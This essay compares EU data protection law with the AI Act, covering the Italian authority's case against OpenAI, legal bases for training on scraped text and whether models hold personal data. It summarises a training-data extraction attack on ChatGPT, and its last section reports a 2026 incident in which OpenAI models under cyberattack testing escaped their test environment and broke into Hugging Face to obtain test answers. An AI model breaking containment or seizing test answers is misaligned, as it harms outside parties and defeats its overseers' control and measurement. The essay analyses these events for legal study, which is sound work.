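# Disanalogies between personal data regulation and AI risk regulation

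## What data protection law and AI risk law each regulate

Personal data regulation governs what organisations may do with information about people. AI risk regulation is newer, and governs AI systems and the models inside them to prevent the harm they could cause. The best-known data law is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied since May 2018. The best-known AI law is the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028.

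Politicians have long presented the GDPR as the model for AI law. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, soon to be President of the European Commission, and the German chancellor Angela Merkel both called for a GDPR for AI, as Siegmann and Anderljung recounted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of whether the EU's AI rules would spread abroad. The GDPR appeals as a model because it is famous, companies around the world changed their products to comply with it, and many AI systems run on information about people. Whether it is a good model depends on what each law covers. The GDPR governs how personal data is handled, while the AI Act governs AI systems as products.

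### The GDPR

The GDPR applies when somebody processes personal data, meaning "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The European Commission's guide *Data protection explained* lists names and home addresses as examples, along with IP addresses, cookie IDs and phones' advertising identifiers. Processing includes collecting, storing, consulting and deleting personal data, as well as shredding documents that contain it. The rules apply regardless of technology, so they cover an alphabetical paper card index as well as a cloud database. They don't cover company registration numbers, data about the dead or irreversibly anonymised data.

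Most duties fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions. In the European Commission's example, a brewery hires a payroll company to pay its staff. The brewery is the controller because it decides who gets paid, how much and when. The payroll company, which supplies the IT system and stores the records, is the processor. If the payroll company used those records for its own purposes, it would become a controller for that use, with a controller's full duties.

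Every use of personal data needs a legal basis. The European Union wrote six of them into Article 6:

- the person has consented;
- a contract with the person requires the processing;
- another law requires it;
- it protects somebody's vital interests;
- it serves a public task;
- it serves the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the person's own interests and rights outweigh them.

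Under the GDPR, processing personal data is lawful only if at least one of six legal bases applies. Consent gets the most public attention because of website pop-ups. Legitimate interests is the most flexible basis because it requires weighing competing interests but does not require anyone's permission.

A controller that has a legal basis must still comply with several principles. Purpose limitation requires it to collect data for specified purposes and not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The brewery that holds bank details to pay wages may not pass them to an advertiser. Data minimisation allows the controller to hold only the data its purpose requires, so the brewery may not keep its brewers' browsing histories. Both principles are in tension with machine learning, because developers generally get better models from more data and often assemble a dataset before they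 know everything they will use it for. Other principles require fairness, transparency, accuracy, security and limits on storage time, and the controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies with all of them.

Data subjects, the people whose data are processed, also have rights against the controller. They can find out what a company holds about them, have it corrected, have it erased in certain circumstances, take it to a competitor, object to its use, and invoke special protections when a machine makes a significant decision about them. They can complain to a data protection authority, an independent national regulator, and claim compensation for damage from unlawful processing. These rights also apply against foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

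### The AI Act

The AI Act applies whether or not a system uses personal data. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers a system that schedules trains as well as one that ranks job applicants. The law's requirements depend on the system's risk tier. The tiers below follow the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act.

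| Tier | Examples | Consequence | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banned | Emotion detection at work, except for medical or safety reasons; certain social scoring | Nobody may sell or use the system for this in the EU | February 2025 |
| High-risk | Certain systems for border control and law enforcement | Strict duties, most of them before sale | December 2027 for uses on the Act's list; August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
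| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must learn that they are dealing with a machine or with generated content | August 2026 |
| Everything else | Spam filters | No duties under the Act | None |

The last row is by far the largest. An estimate from the time of the Commission's proposal put it at 85% of AI systems. The AI Act imposes no duties on a system unless it falls into one of the upper tiers, which is nearly the reverse of the GDPR, where all processing of personal data is unlawful unless the controller can show a legal basis.

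The duties for high-risk systems resemble those on a manufacturer of lifts or medical devices. The supplier must run a risk management system, control the quality of its data, keep logs, make human oversight possible, write instructions for use and register the system in an EU database. The system must also pass a conformity assessment, a check against the legal requirements before sale. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which is the use the supplier specifies.

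The Act calls that supplier the provider, meaning the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses the system in its work. These roles do not correspond to the GDPR's controller and processor, so a firm has to work out its position under each law separately. If an employer uses software that ranks job applicants, the employer is normally the controller under the GDPR, because it decides why and how to process the applicants' data. The software company is at most its processor, so the main burden falls on the employer. Under the AI Act the main burden falls on the software company, since the Act puts obligations mostly on developers, as *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) observes.

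The tiers sort systems by use, but a general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into very different products. According to Chun and colleagues, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 surprised European policymakers, and they added a parallel track to the draft law. The resulting chapter covers the model itself, before anyone builds it into a product. All providers of such models have transparency duties, including a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of the most advanced models must also manage systemic risk, which is large-scale risk arising from the models' capabilities. For now, the Act presumes that a model poses this risk based on the amount of computation used to train it. These rules have applied since August 2025.

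### Horizontal and sectoral law

Both EU laws are horizontal, meaning they apply across the whole economy. A bakery and a bank must both follow the GDPR. Sectoral law covers one field at a time, so it works best when every important company belongs to a sector. The United States is the usual example. It has separate federal laws for medical records and credit reports, but Siegmann and Anderljung found no general federal privacy law there in 2022, although California and Virginia had passed broad state laws with many similarities to the GDPR. Chun and colleagues also describe American AI policy as sectoral. They say it is fragmented and lacks an overall design, but experts in each field can turn broad goals into clear rules and enforce them quickly.

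### Why people reach for the analogy

Siegmann and Anderljung list four similarities between data protection and AI regulation. Both apply to the same companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Both regulate the market for consumer technology. The same systems and products often fall under both. And data, which the GDPR regulates, are an input to machine learning.

Siegmann and Anderljung add that data protection is itself a form of AI regulation. A controller must process data fairly, which is a problem for a company whose model learned from biased records. People are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, though scholars dispute whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The four similarities support the analogy, but they concern who is regulated and what they work with, not the kind of harm the law is supposed to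 prevent. A precedent could therefore share all four and still address the wrong problem. Siegmann and Anderljung also suspected that politicians might have liked the comparison because it made their AI plans look more impressive.

Siegmann and Anderljung wanted to forecast whether the AI Act would have a Brussels Effect, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. This can happen de facto, when companies sell the EU-compliant version of a product elsewhere because one version is cheaper than two, or de jure, when other governments copy the law. The GDPR spread in both ways. In 2019 and 2020 alone, 13 countries adopted data privacy laws for the first time and another 13 updated theirs, almost all under the GDPR's influence. Siegmann and Anderljung thought parts of the AI Act would probably spread too, but they doubted that the GDPR's success was much evidence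 for this.

One reason EU data rules may spread abroad more easily than many AI rules is that they apply earlier in production. Data collection comes near the beginning, so a company that wants to follow EU rules in Europe and looser rules elsewhere must run separate data systems from then on. Splitting a product this way is called forking, and to avoid it, it often makes sense to apply the EU standard everywhere. Many AI rules apply later. For example, a company can wait until the end of production to add a notice telling users that they are talking to a chatbot, and add it only in Europe. Even with data, companies don't always extend EU protections to everyone. When WhatsApp changed its privacy terms in 2021, it imposed some of the most criticised parts only on users outside Europe.

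Another reason is that the GDPR can apply to organizations outside the EU, which increased the number that had to comply. This contrast looks weaker now than in 2022, because the AI Act also covers foreign providers that sell into the EU and, as Chun and colleagues point out, systems whose output people use there.

Under the GDPR, the European Commission can issue an adequacy decision, a finding that another country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there from the EU without further safeguards. By 2022 it had approved 14 jurisdictions, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand. A government that copies the GDPR can therefore make it easier for its companies to receive data from the EU. The AI Act has no equivalent decision, so a government that copies it must want either the rules themselves or easier trade.

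Four years on, the most important part of the forecast remains untested. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to carry EU standards abroad above all for high-risk systems, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. The rules for these systems do not apply yet even in Europe. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028. According to its preamble, the reason was that technical standards and national governments' preparations were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This counts somewhat against the forecast, which assumed that the EU is unusually good at writing rules that companies can follow. Early signs of whether companies carry EU standards abroad are more likely to come from the rules for general-purpose models.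 These were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal, but Siegmann and Anderljung had foreseen that lawmakers might add them.

### Rights and risk

A common slogan is that the GDPR is about rights and the AI Act is about risk. The two ideas lead to different kinds of law. A right belongs to a particular person, who can invoke it even when the harm is small and the benefit to everyone else is large. Risk regulation addresses harm across a population and concentrates effort where harm is likely or severe, which usually means tolerating some harm.

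The slogan is only half true of the two statutes, though, because many duties in the GDPR also depend on risk. Article 24 scales the controller's general duty of compliance to the risk for people's rights and freedoms. Article 25 does the same for the safeguards that a controller must build into its systems from the design stage, and Article 32 requires security "appropriate to the risk". Under Article 35, a controller planning processing that is likely to create a high risk must first assess its impact on the protection of personal data. The duty to tell the authority about a data breach, normally within 72 hours, doesn't apply if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

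The AI Act contains some rights. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a regulator about a breach of the Act. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. A threat to fundamental rights, like a threat to safety, can also put a system in the Act's banned or high-risk category. According to Chun and colleagues, the Act began as a product safety law, and the European Parliament then added a fundamental rights agenda despite pressure from the Commission.

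Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, go much further. They deny that the EU's technology rules, including the GDPR, are rights-based in substance, and argue that the EU uses rights as instruments for managing risk and keeping institutions stable. They argue mainly against Bradford's *Digital Empires* (2023), which describes European regulation as driven by rights, American regulation by markets, and Chinese regulation by the state. Mei and Sag trace the EU's approach to the efforts of rival European states, since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, to keep any one power from dominating the continent. They also compare EU and US law in five fields, from data privacy to misinformation. They argue that other democracies should not adopt EU rules merely because those rules are written in the language of rights, though they do not conclude that the American approach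 is better.

This is sound advice for lawmakers elsewhere, but it is less convincing as an account of the GDPR, because a right's legal effect is separate from the motive behind it. Someone who gets a company to erase an old file has exercised a right, whatever European diplomats intended in the seventeenth century. The argument would also make the GDPR a better precedent for the AI Act, because if both laws are fundamentally systems for managing risk, they share a method as well as a vocabulary.

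The GDPR and the AI Act differ in the risks they cover. The GDPR's assessments concern risks to people's rights and freedoms from the processing of personal data. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the harm can come from any kind of data and fall on anyone.

### Where the precedent might break

Because of this difference, the privacy precedent might fail in four places. Reading the statutes is not enough to judge how serious these failures would be, because that depends on how the statutes apply to actual products, companies and incidents.

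The most basic difference is that AI can cause harm without involving personal data. The GDPR covers personal data breaches, in which information about people is lost, destroyed, altered or exposed. The AI Act defines a broader set of serious incidents, including deaths, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. An AI system that mismanages a water supply could cause all of these without processing any personal data. However, many AI systems do process personal data, and an authority that can order a company to stop processing it can put strong pressure on the company even when the authority's main concern is something else.

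Product and catastrophic risks raise a different difficulty, because the GDPR gives each person claims over their own information. It is hard to see who would bring such a claim over a badly designed machine controller that has not yet injured anyone, let alone over a model that might one day help cause a disaster. Those who find the precedent useful can reply that the GDPR also requires some risks to be assessed in advance, and that lawmakers can require similar assessments for AI systems even where no personal data is processed.

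The GDPR is deliberately neutral about technology, so its rules automatically cover new ways of processing data. The AI Act names particular uses and kinds of model, so it goes out of date faster. The Commission can update the list of high-risk uses and the threshold for systemic risk by itself, but most other changes need a new law. When apps that generate fake nude images of real people became widespread, the European Union had to amend the list of banned practices less than two years after the Act came into force.

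Finally, the analogy may fail for companies that belong to no sector. A developer may sell one general-purpose model to hospitals, banks and schools, but health law and banking law govern those customers rather than the developer. The GDPR applies across sectors, so it does cover the developer, but only as a handler of personal data. Much of what makes such a model useful or dangerous doesn't depend on whose data went into it.

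## ChatGPT and the Italian data protection authority: what privacy law can reach in a general-purpose model

The GDPR covers developers of general-purpose models because they train on text copied from the web, which is full of personal data. In spring 2023 the Italian data protection authority acted on this basis against OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, and people in Italy could not use the chatbot for four weeks. The case shows fairly precisely which parts of such a product a privacy regulator can change.

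### The order of March 2023

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that strangers might also have seen names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. The bug may have exposed the data of 440 people in Italy, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority's final decision in the case. The authority learned of the bug from the press and opened an investigation, which soon went well beyond the bug itself.

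On 30 March its president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The order had four grounds:

- OpenAI did not properly inform users, or other people whose data it had collected, about what it did with the data;
- it had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models;
- ChatGPT sometimes gave out false information, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate personal data;
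- nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI meant the service for people over 13, so children might receive unsuitable answers.

OpenAI blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. On 11 April the authority set conditions for suspending the ban. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures, seven of which OpenAI had to complete first. On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had done so, and service resumed in Italy. According to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), the changes included additional information for users and non-users across Europe and, in some cases, outside it.

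| Ground | What OpenAI changed by 28 April | What stayed open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | A privacy notice about training, with a link that people see before they sign up | Whether people who never visit the site would learn of it |
| Legal basis | Named legitimate interests as its basis for training; added forms for objecting | Whether legitimate interests can justify the training |
| Accuracy | A form and an email address for requests | How to correct a false statement inside the model |
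| Age | New users enter a date of birth; under-13s cannot register, and those aged 13 to 17 confirm a parent's consent | Whether users tell the truth |

The two remaining measures had later deadlines. One was a plan for real age verification, for which OpenAI chose an outside company, Yoti, in September 2023. Yoti offered to check identity documents or estimate a user's age from a selfie, with an error of 1.79 years. The other was an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites. OpenAI had to agree the content with the authority, but it placed notices in two newspapers and gave an interview to one of them without doing so, and the authority objected.

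None of the nine measures limited what ChatGPT could do. The authority did not ask OpenAI to test whether the model could help someone write malicious software, or what it would tell a user in a medical emergency. Even when the authority worried about unsuitable answers to children, it required age checks rather than changes to the answers. Only the measure on accuracy concerned the model's output. It required OpenAI to correct false information about people or, where correction was technically impossible, to erase their data. OpenAI had the most trouble with this measure, and in April 2023 it could only tell the authority that it was still researching how to make corrections.

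The order was limited because the authority enforces the GDPR, which sets no standard for how capable or dangerous a model may be. Even so, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary on the case, credits the order with prompting concrete changes within weeks to a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

### The fine and its annulment

In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a new six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had reported the bug to the Irish data protection authority but not to the Italian one, had informed people poorly, had failed to check users' ages and had not run the first campaign as ordered. It also found that OpenAI could not show it had identified a legal basis for training before launching ChatGPT.

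The authority based that last finding on dates. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but the first drafts of its data protection impact assessment and legitimate interests assessment dated from 24 February 2023. The GDPR requires a controller to be able to demonstrate compliance, so the late documents were enough to establish a breach. The authority did not have to examine the model or show that anyone had suffered harm. OpenAI objected that it had collected the web data before it offered any service in the EU, when the GDPR did not yet apply to it. The authority therefore counted the breach from the launch date.

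OpenAI set up in Dublin during the case, so Garante Privacy left the Irish authority to decide whether legitimate interests can justify training on scraped text, along with the complaint about accuracy. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with an establishment in the EU answers for its cross-border processing mainly to the authority of that country. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's establishment on 15 February 2024. The Italian authority reasoned that Ireland was responsible for breaches still continuing on that date, and that it could itself punish those that had already ended.

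OpenAI challenged the fine in court, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the authority no longer had the power to make it. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Under that opinion, when a company sets up in the EU during an investigation, the case moves to the authority of the country where it sets up, unless there is already a final decision. The Italian authority had opened the penalty proceedings lawfully in January 2024, but it decided them nine months after Ireland had taken over. The judge found no legal basis for treating finished breaches differently from continuing ones, and added that doing so would force a court to examine the substance of a case to determine who may decide it.

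The court did not examine OpenAI's nine other objections, so it did not clear the company or rule on training. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum commentary, the findings of non-compliance are hard to contest on their merits. In March 2026 the authority had not yet decided whether to appeal.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a 2026 article on the European Law Blog, sets out a troubling consequence of the judgment. The Irish authority gets its power from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which did not exist at the time of the launch. If the Irish authority cannot punish the earlier conduct and the other authorities no longer may, nobody can. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has no establishment in the EU, and about a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel. On the Roman court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end all of those cases by opening an office in the EU a month before the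 first fine. The wording of the 2019 opinion largely supports the court, since it refers to *any* pending case. But the opinion was mainly meant for breaches that continue after the move, and the article may well be right that the EU's Court of Justice should settle the point.

Cross-border cases are generally slow, and the annulled fine was the only final decision any European authority had taken on the period of ChatGPT's launch. Authorities have achieved more without fines. In June 2024, under pressure from the Irish authority, Meta paused its plan to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It resumed nearly a year later with better notices and easier ways to object. X permanently stopped using some European users' public posts to train its chatbot Grok after the Irish authority went to the High Court in Dublin in August 2024. The Italian authority has kept fining chatbot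 companies for the same kinds of failings. In July 2026, it fined the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000 for poor notices, a late impact assessment and weak age checks, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor.

### The six legal bases and scraped text

The question that went to Ireland matters to every developer of a language model. In *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking*, Wolff, Lehr and Yoo (2024) found that none of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR fits training on text scraped from the web. The text being public doesn't help the developer, because the GDPR protects public personal data too.

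Three of the GDPR's legal bases do not apply, because no law obliges a company to train a chatbot, the training does not protect anybody's vital interests, and a private developer is not carrying out a public task. Consent and contract both require the agreement of each person in the data. Someone who copies millions of web pages has no contact with the people mentioned on them and often no way to find them. The GDPR accepts any clear affirmative act as consent, so Wolff and her co-authors would be wrong to insist on consent in writing, but a developer that cannot reach people cannot get their consent in any form.

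The remaining legal basis is legitimate interests. Wolff and colleagues note that the GDPR's preamble connects this basis with a relevant relationship between the controller and the person, such as that between a company and its client, and with what the person could reasonably expect when the data were collected. A developer has no such relationship with the people whose words it scraped, and few of them expected to help train a model. They also have a right to object, which is hard to honour for data taken from the open web. Wolff and colleagues conclude that these obstacles make the basis essentially inapplicable.

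The EDPB took a more permissive position in December 2024 in Opinion 28/2024, the first Europe-wide guidance on training and using AI models. The Irish authority had requested the Opinion during the pause in Meta's plans. Under the Opinion, a developer may rely on legitimate interests if it passes a three-step test. First, it must name a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as building a conversational assistant. Second, it must show that the processing is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. Third, the rights and interests of the people in the data must not outweigh the developer's interest. Authorities weigh factors including where the data came from, whether people knew that their data were online, and what the developer did to protect them. A developer can improve its position by, for example, leaving out certain websites or letting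 people object without giving a reason.

The EDPB's reading is closer to the text, because the preamble offers the client relationship as an example of when a legitimate interest could exist, not as a condition. But people's expectations still matter in the balancing step. Someone who described an illness on a forum in 2009 did not foresee a language model, and a notice on OpenAI's website is unlikely to reach that person.

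In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted this legal basis in an easier case, when it refused a consumer organisation's request to stop Meta from training AI on its adult users' public posts. Because these users had accounts, Meta could tell them about its plans and give them a form for objecting. People who appear in scraped text usually get neither notice nor a form, so the ruling helps a company that trains on its own platform more than one that trains on the web at large.

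### Whether a model contains personal data

A separate dispute is whether the finished model contains personal data. Training turns text into weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds. If the weights contain personal data, any company that stores or runs the model is processing that data, and the people it relates to have rights against the company. If they do not, the GDPR applies to the training text and to whatever the model writes about people, but not to the model itself.

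OpenAI took the narrower view at its hearing before the Italian authority in April 2024. It said the model consists of numbers and code that tend to link each word to the most probable next one, and is not a database. Before training, a developer splits text into numbered fragments called tokens, and OpenAI argued that personal data lose their material form at that point. Hamburg's data protection authority reached a similar conclusion in a discussion paper of July 2024, reasoning that tokens and the learned relations between them contain no information about an identifiable person, and that extracting training text from a model may take disproportionate effort. On this view, people can demand correction or erasure of what a chatbot writes about them, but have no rights over the model itself.

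Experiments on memorisation are evidence against this. Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2 generate large amounts of text. They selected 1,800 passages that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 came word for word from its training data. Some contained real people's names and contact details, and the model could reproduce passages that appeared in only one training document. Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, attacked ChatGPT itself by telling it to repeat a single word forever. It eventually produced other text instead, some of it copied from its training data. With about $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, including personal information.

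However, the recovered passages were a tiny part of the training data, and an ordinary user does not ask a chatbot to repeat one word forever. Developers can also reduce memorisation. OpenAI told the Italian authority that it excluded sites with large amounts of personal data, filtered the data used in later stages of training, and trained its models to refuse requests for private information. A model may also produce a true statement about someone by a plausible guess, without having stored it.

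Still, the experiments rule out the claim that language models never contain personal data, and an attack that costs $200 is hard to call disproportionate. They do not establish that every model contains data about everyone in its training text. Opinion 28/2024 is consistent with both points. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data about a person is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities assess this model by model, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, and can ask the developer for its documentation and the results of its tests against known attacks. A developer that relies on anonymity to stay outside the GDPR has to keep testing, because a new attack can change the assessment.

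### Why erasure is hard

A company can find and delete a person's row in a database, but a model has no such row. Each passage in the training text slightly shifts a great many weights, which also hold what the model learned from everything else. The sure way to remove one person's influence is to retrain the model without that person's data, which is slow and very expensive for a large model. Less expensive methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust a finished model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on certain data. These methods are approximate, and verifying that the information is gone and will not come back under a cleverly worded question is difficult.

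OpenAI told the Italian authority that when it accepts an erasure request, it stops ChatGPT from returning the data in conversations and leaves the data out of training for future models. It also said that when someone complains of a false statement, it tries to correct the model through further training and otherwise blocks the output. Blocking output hides the information from most users, which may be what the person cares about, but it doesn't change the current model's weights.

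Blocking answers also works badly for corrections. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy campaign group based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. A company can block every answer about someone's date of birth, but that does not make the model give the right date.

Wolff and colleagues hold that a controller faced with a valid request would have to remove the data's effect from the algorithm or delete the algorithm. Under Opinion 28/2024, authorities can respond to unlawful training with a fine, a temporary ban or an order to erase part of the dataset. Where that is not enough, they can order the developer to delete the model. But their measures must be proportionate, and an authority is unlikely to destroy a product with hundreds of millions of users because of one person's address. In practice,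 this leaves a wide gap between a filter, which may do too little, and deletion, which would usually do far too much.

Under the Opinion, a company that deploys another developer's model should make an appropriate check of whether the developer trained it lawfully. But if an unlawfully trained model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, and the earlier breach does not make that operation unlawful.

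### Inputs, outputs and proof

Wolff and colleagues contrast the GDPR, which regulates data as an input to processing, with the EU's AI Act, which regulates the outputs of AI systems and how people use them. They argue that general-purpose models fit neither approach well. A developer cannot limit data to a specified purpose when its model has no single purpose, and for the same reason it cannot meaningfully assess the risk of everything others may do with the model.

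The Italian authority's complaint about accuracy concerned ChatGPT's false outputs. The GDPR covers outputs only if they contain personal data. A wrong date of birth therefore falls within the remit of a data protection authority, but a wrong dose of medicine in an answer to an anonymous user generally does not, although the wrong dose is much more dangerous.

Their other main argument is that a breach of the GDPR is easier to prove, because an authority need only show that a developer trained a model on personal data without an adequate legal basis. It is far less clear what a regulator would have to show to prove that a developer had done too little to reduce risk. They therefore predicted that regulators might come to rely on the GDPR and leave the AI Act largely symbolic.

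The Italian case partly supports this. The authority established its finding on legal basis from a launch date and the dates on two documents, and no regulator could show that a model was insufficiently safe that way. But only missing paperwork is this easy to prove. Once a developer has written its assessment and claims a legitimate interest, the authority has to argue about necessity and the balance of interests, and under Opinion 28/2024 that argument can go either way. The case then resembles a dispute over whether a developer did enough about risk.

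Wolff, Lehr and Yoo also made their comparison while lawmakers were still rewriting the draft AI Act in response to ChatGPT. That draft made developers responsible for reducing risk in whatever their customers built, and it would have been very hard to prove or disprove that developers had done this. The final Act also contains duties that are easier to check, such as publishing a summary of training content. A regulator can see whether the summary exists, much as the Italian authority could see the date on OpenAI's assessment.

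How easy a violation is to prove is separate from how important it is. A regulator can easily show that a notice was missing, but a missing notice is weak evidence about whether a model is safe to use in a hospital.

### What the Data Omnibus would change

The European Commission wants to settle some of these questions by amending the GDPR. Its November 2025 proposal, the Data Omnibus, would add an article stating that a controller may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems and models. The controller would still have to meet the balancing test and obtain consent where another law requires it. It would also have to minimise data when choosing sources and training the model, protect against disclosure of data that remain in the model, tell people more about what it does, and give them an unconditional right to object.

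Much of this repeats the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, but a statute would bind courts, which the opinion does not. It would establish that legitimate interests can apply to scraped text, though authorities could still find that a particular developer failed the test.

The proposal goes further on sensitive data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing information about matters such as health, religion and sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one. Anyone who scrapes the web will collect such information. The Commission's draft would add an exception for sensitive data that remain in a training set or model despite the developer's efforts to avoid them. A developer that found such data would have to remove them or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep them from influencing outputs or reaching other people. Removing data from a large language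 model may require retraining it, so developers of these models would probably use the second option in most cases.

The Commission also proposed to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. This could affect the dispute about models, because a company that runs someone else's model might argue that it cannot identify anybody from the weights, so the GDPR does not apply to its copy.

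The group noyb opposes the plan, arguing that the GDPR has always been neutral about technology and that the draft would favour one risky technology. A company might be allowed to do with an AI system what it could not do with an ordinary database. This objection is stronger against the words "operate AI systems" than against the rule on training, because training is a fairly distinct activity, whereas almost any business software may soon contain some AI. However, the draft would not make all such processing lawful, because the balancing test stays.

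noyb also argues that a right to object is of little use to people who do not know which companies hold their data. The Italian case bears this out. OpenAI told the authority that it had received no complaints or requests between November 2022 and March 2023, and inferred that users had suffered no harm. The authority noted that OpenAI had given people no information about training during those months, and that without it they could not exercise their rights. People who did not use ChatGPT had no means of opting out at all until the authority intervened.

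The Council, which represents the national governments, set out its position in October 2026. The text was still under negotiation late in the year, so the final law may differ from the Commission's draft.

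## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: harm that does not depend on personal data

The Italian authority could act against OpenAI because the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data and collected more from its users. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Personal data played at most a minor part in this incident.

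### The intrusion and the reaction in Brussels

Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said an autonomous AI agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached data about customers or partners, and it had informed law enforcement.

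On 21 July OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the agent ran on its models. The company had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safeguards deliberately switched off. The models left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, from a model family that OpenAI had launched earlier that month, as the German broadcaster DW reported. The other was a more capable research prototype, which OpenAI later said it had never intended to release and had deactivated.

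The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The European Commission apparently knew earlier. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI had informed the Commission before the incident became public. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to regulators, not to Parliament or the public, so Benifei's account could be true even if OpenAI fully complied with the Act.

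The Commission spoke more sharply as other incidents came to light. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier warned that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls recall the harshest measure in the AI Act and notes that the Commission had not previously raised it in public over specific incidents. Such an order normally follows a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The Commission did not have these powers during the intrusion, because it could enforce general-purpose model developers' existing duties only from 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

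### The intrusion under the GDPR

The GDPR's breach rules apply only if the intruder reached personal data, and it is unclear whether it did. The models were trying to get test answers, which are not personal data. However, the internal datasets may have contained information about people, and a credential can be personal data if it belongs to a particular employee. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, records that no customer data were stolen, but Hugging Face had not finished checking when it published its statement.

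If personal data were involved, Hugging Face was the controller for its users' and employees' data. OpenAI's role is harder to classify. It designed the test, but it did not choose Hugging Face as a target or decide to collect anything there. Its models did both, and a model cannot be a controller because the GDPR gives this role only to people and organisations. An authority could argue that a company that sets a goal and leaves its models to find the means is responsible for the means they find. If that argument succeeded, OpenAI would be a controller for whatever personal data its models took. To fine OpenAI, the authority would still have to show that the infringement was intentional or negligent, as the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023). The outcome would then probably depend on how carefully OpenAI had contained its test.

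The 72-hour notice is simpler. The controller must send it, so Hugging Face would have to do so unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The 72 hours start when the company becomes aware of a breach of personal data, and it can supply details later. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. In its July statement, Hugging Face mentions law enforcement but no data protection authority. It had reported an earlier breach to both, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. The omission is weak evidence that the company sent no notice in 2026, because it could have sent one without announcing it.

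The more serious limitation is that the victim files the notice. On 16 July Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. The authority would have learned from a complete, timely notice which data were exposed and how the company was responding, but nothing about OpenAI or its test.

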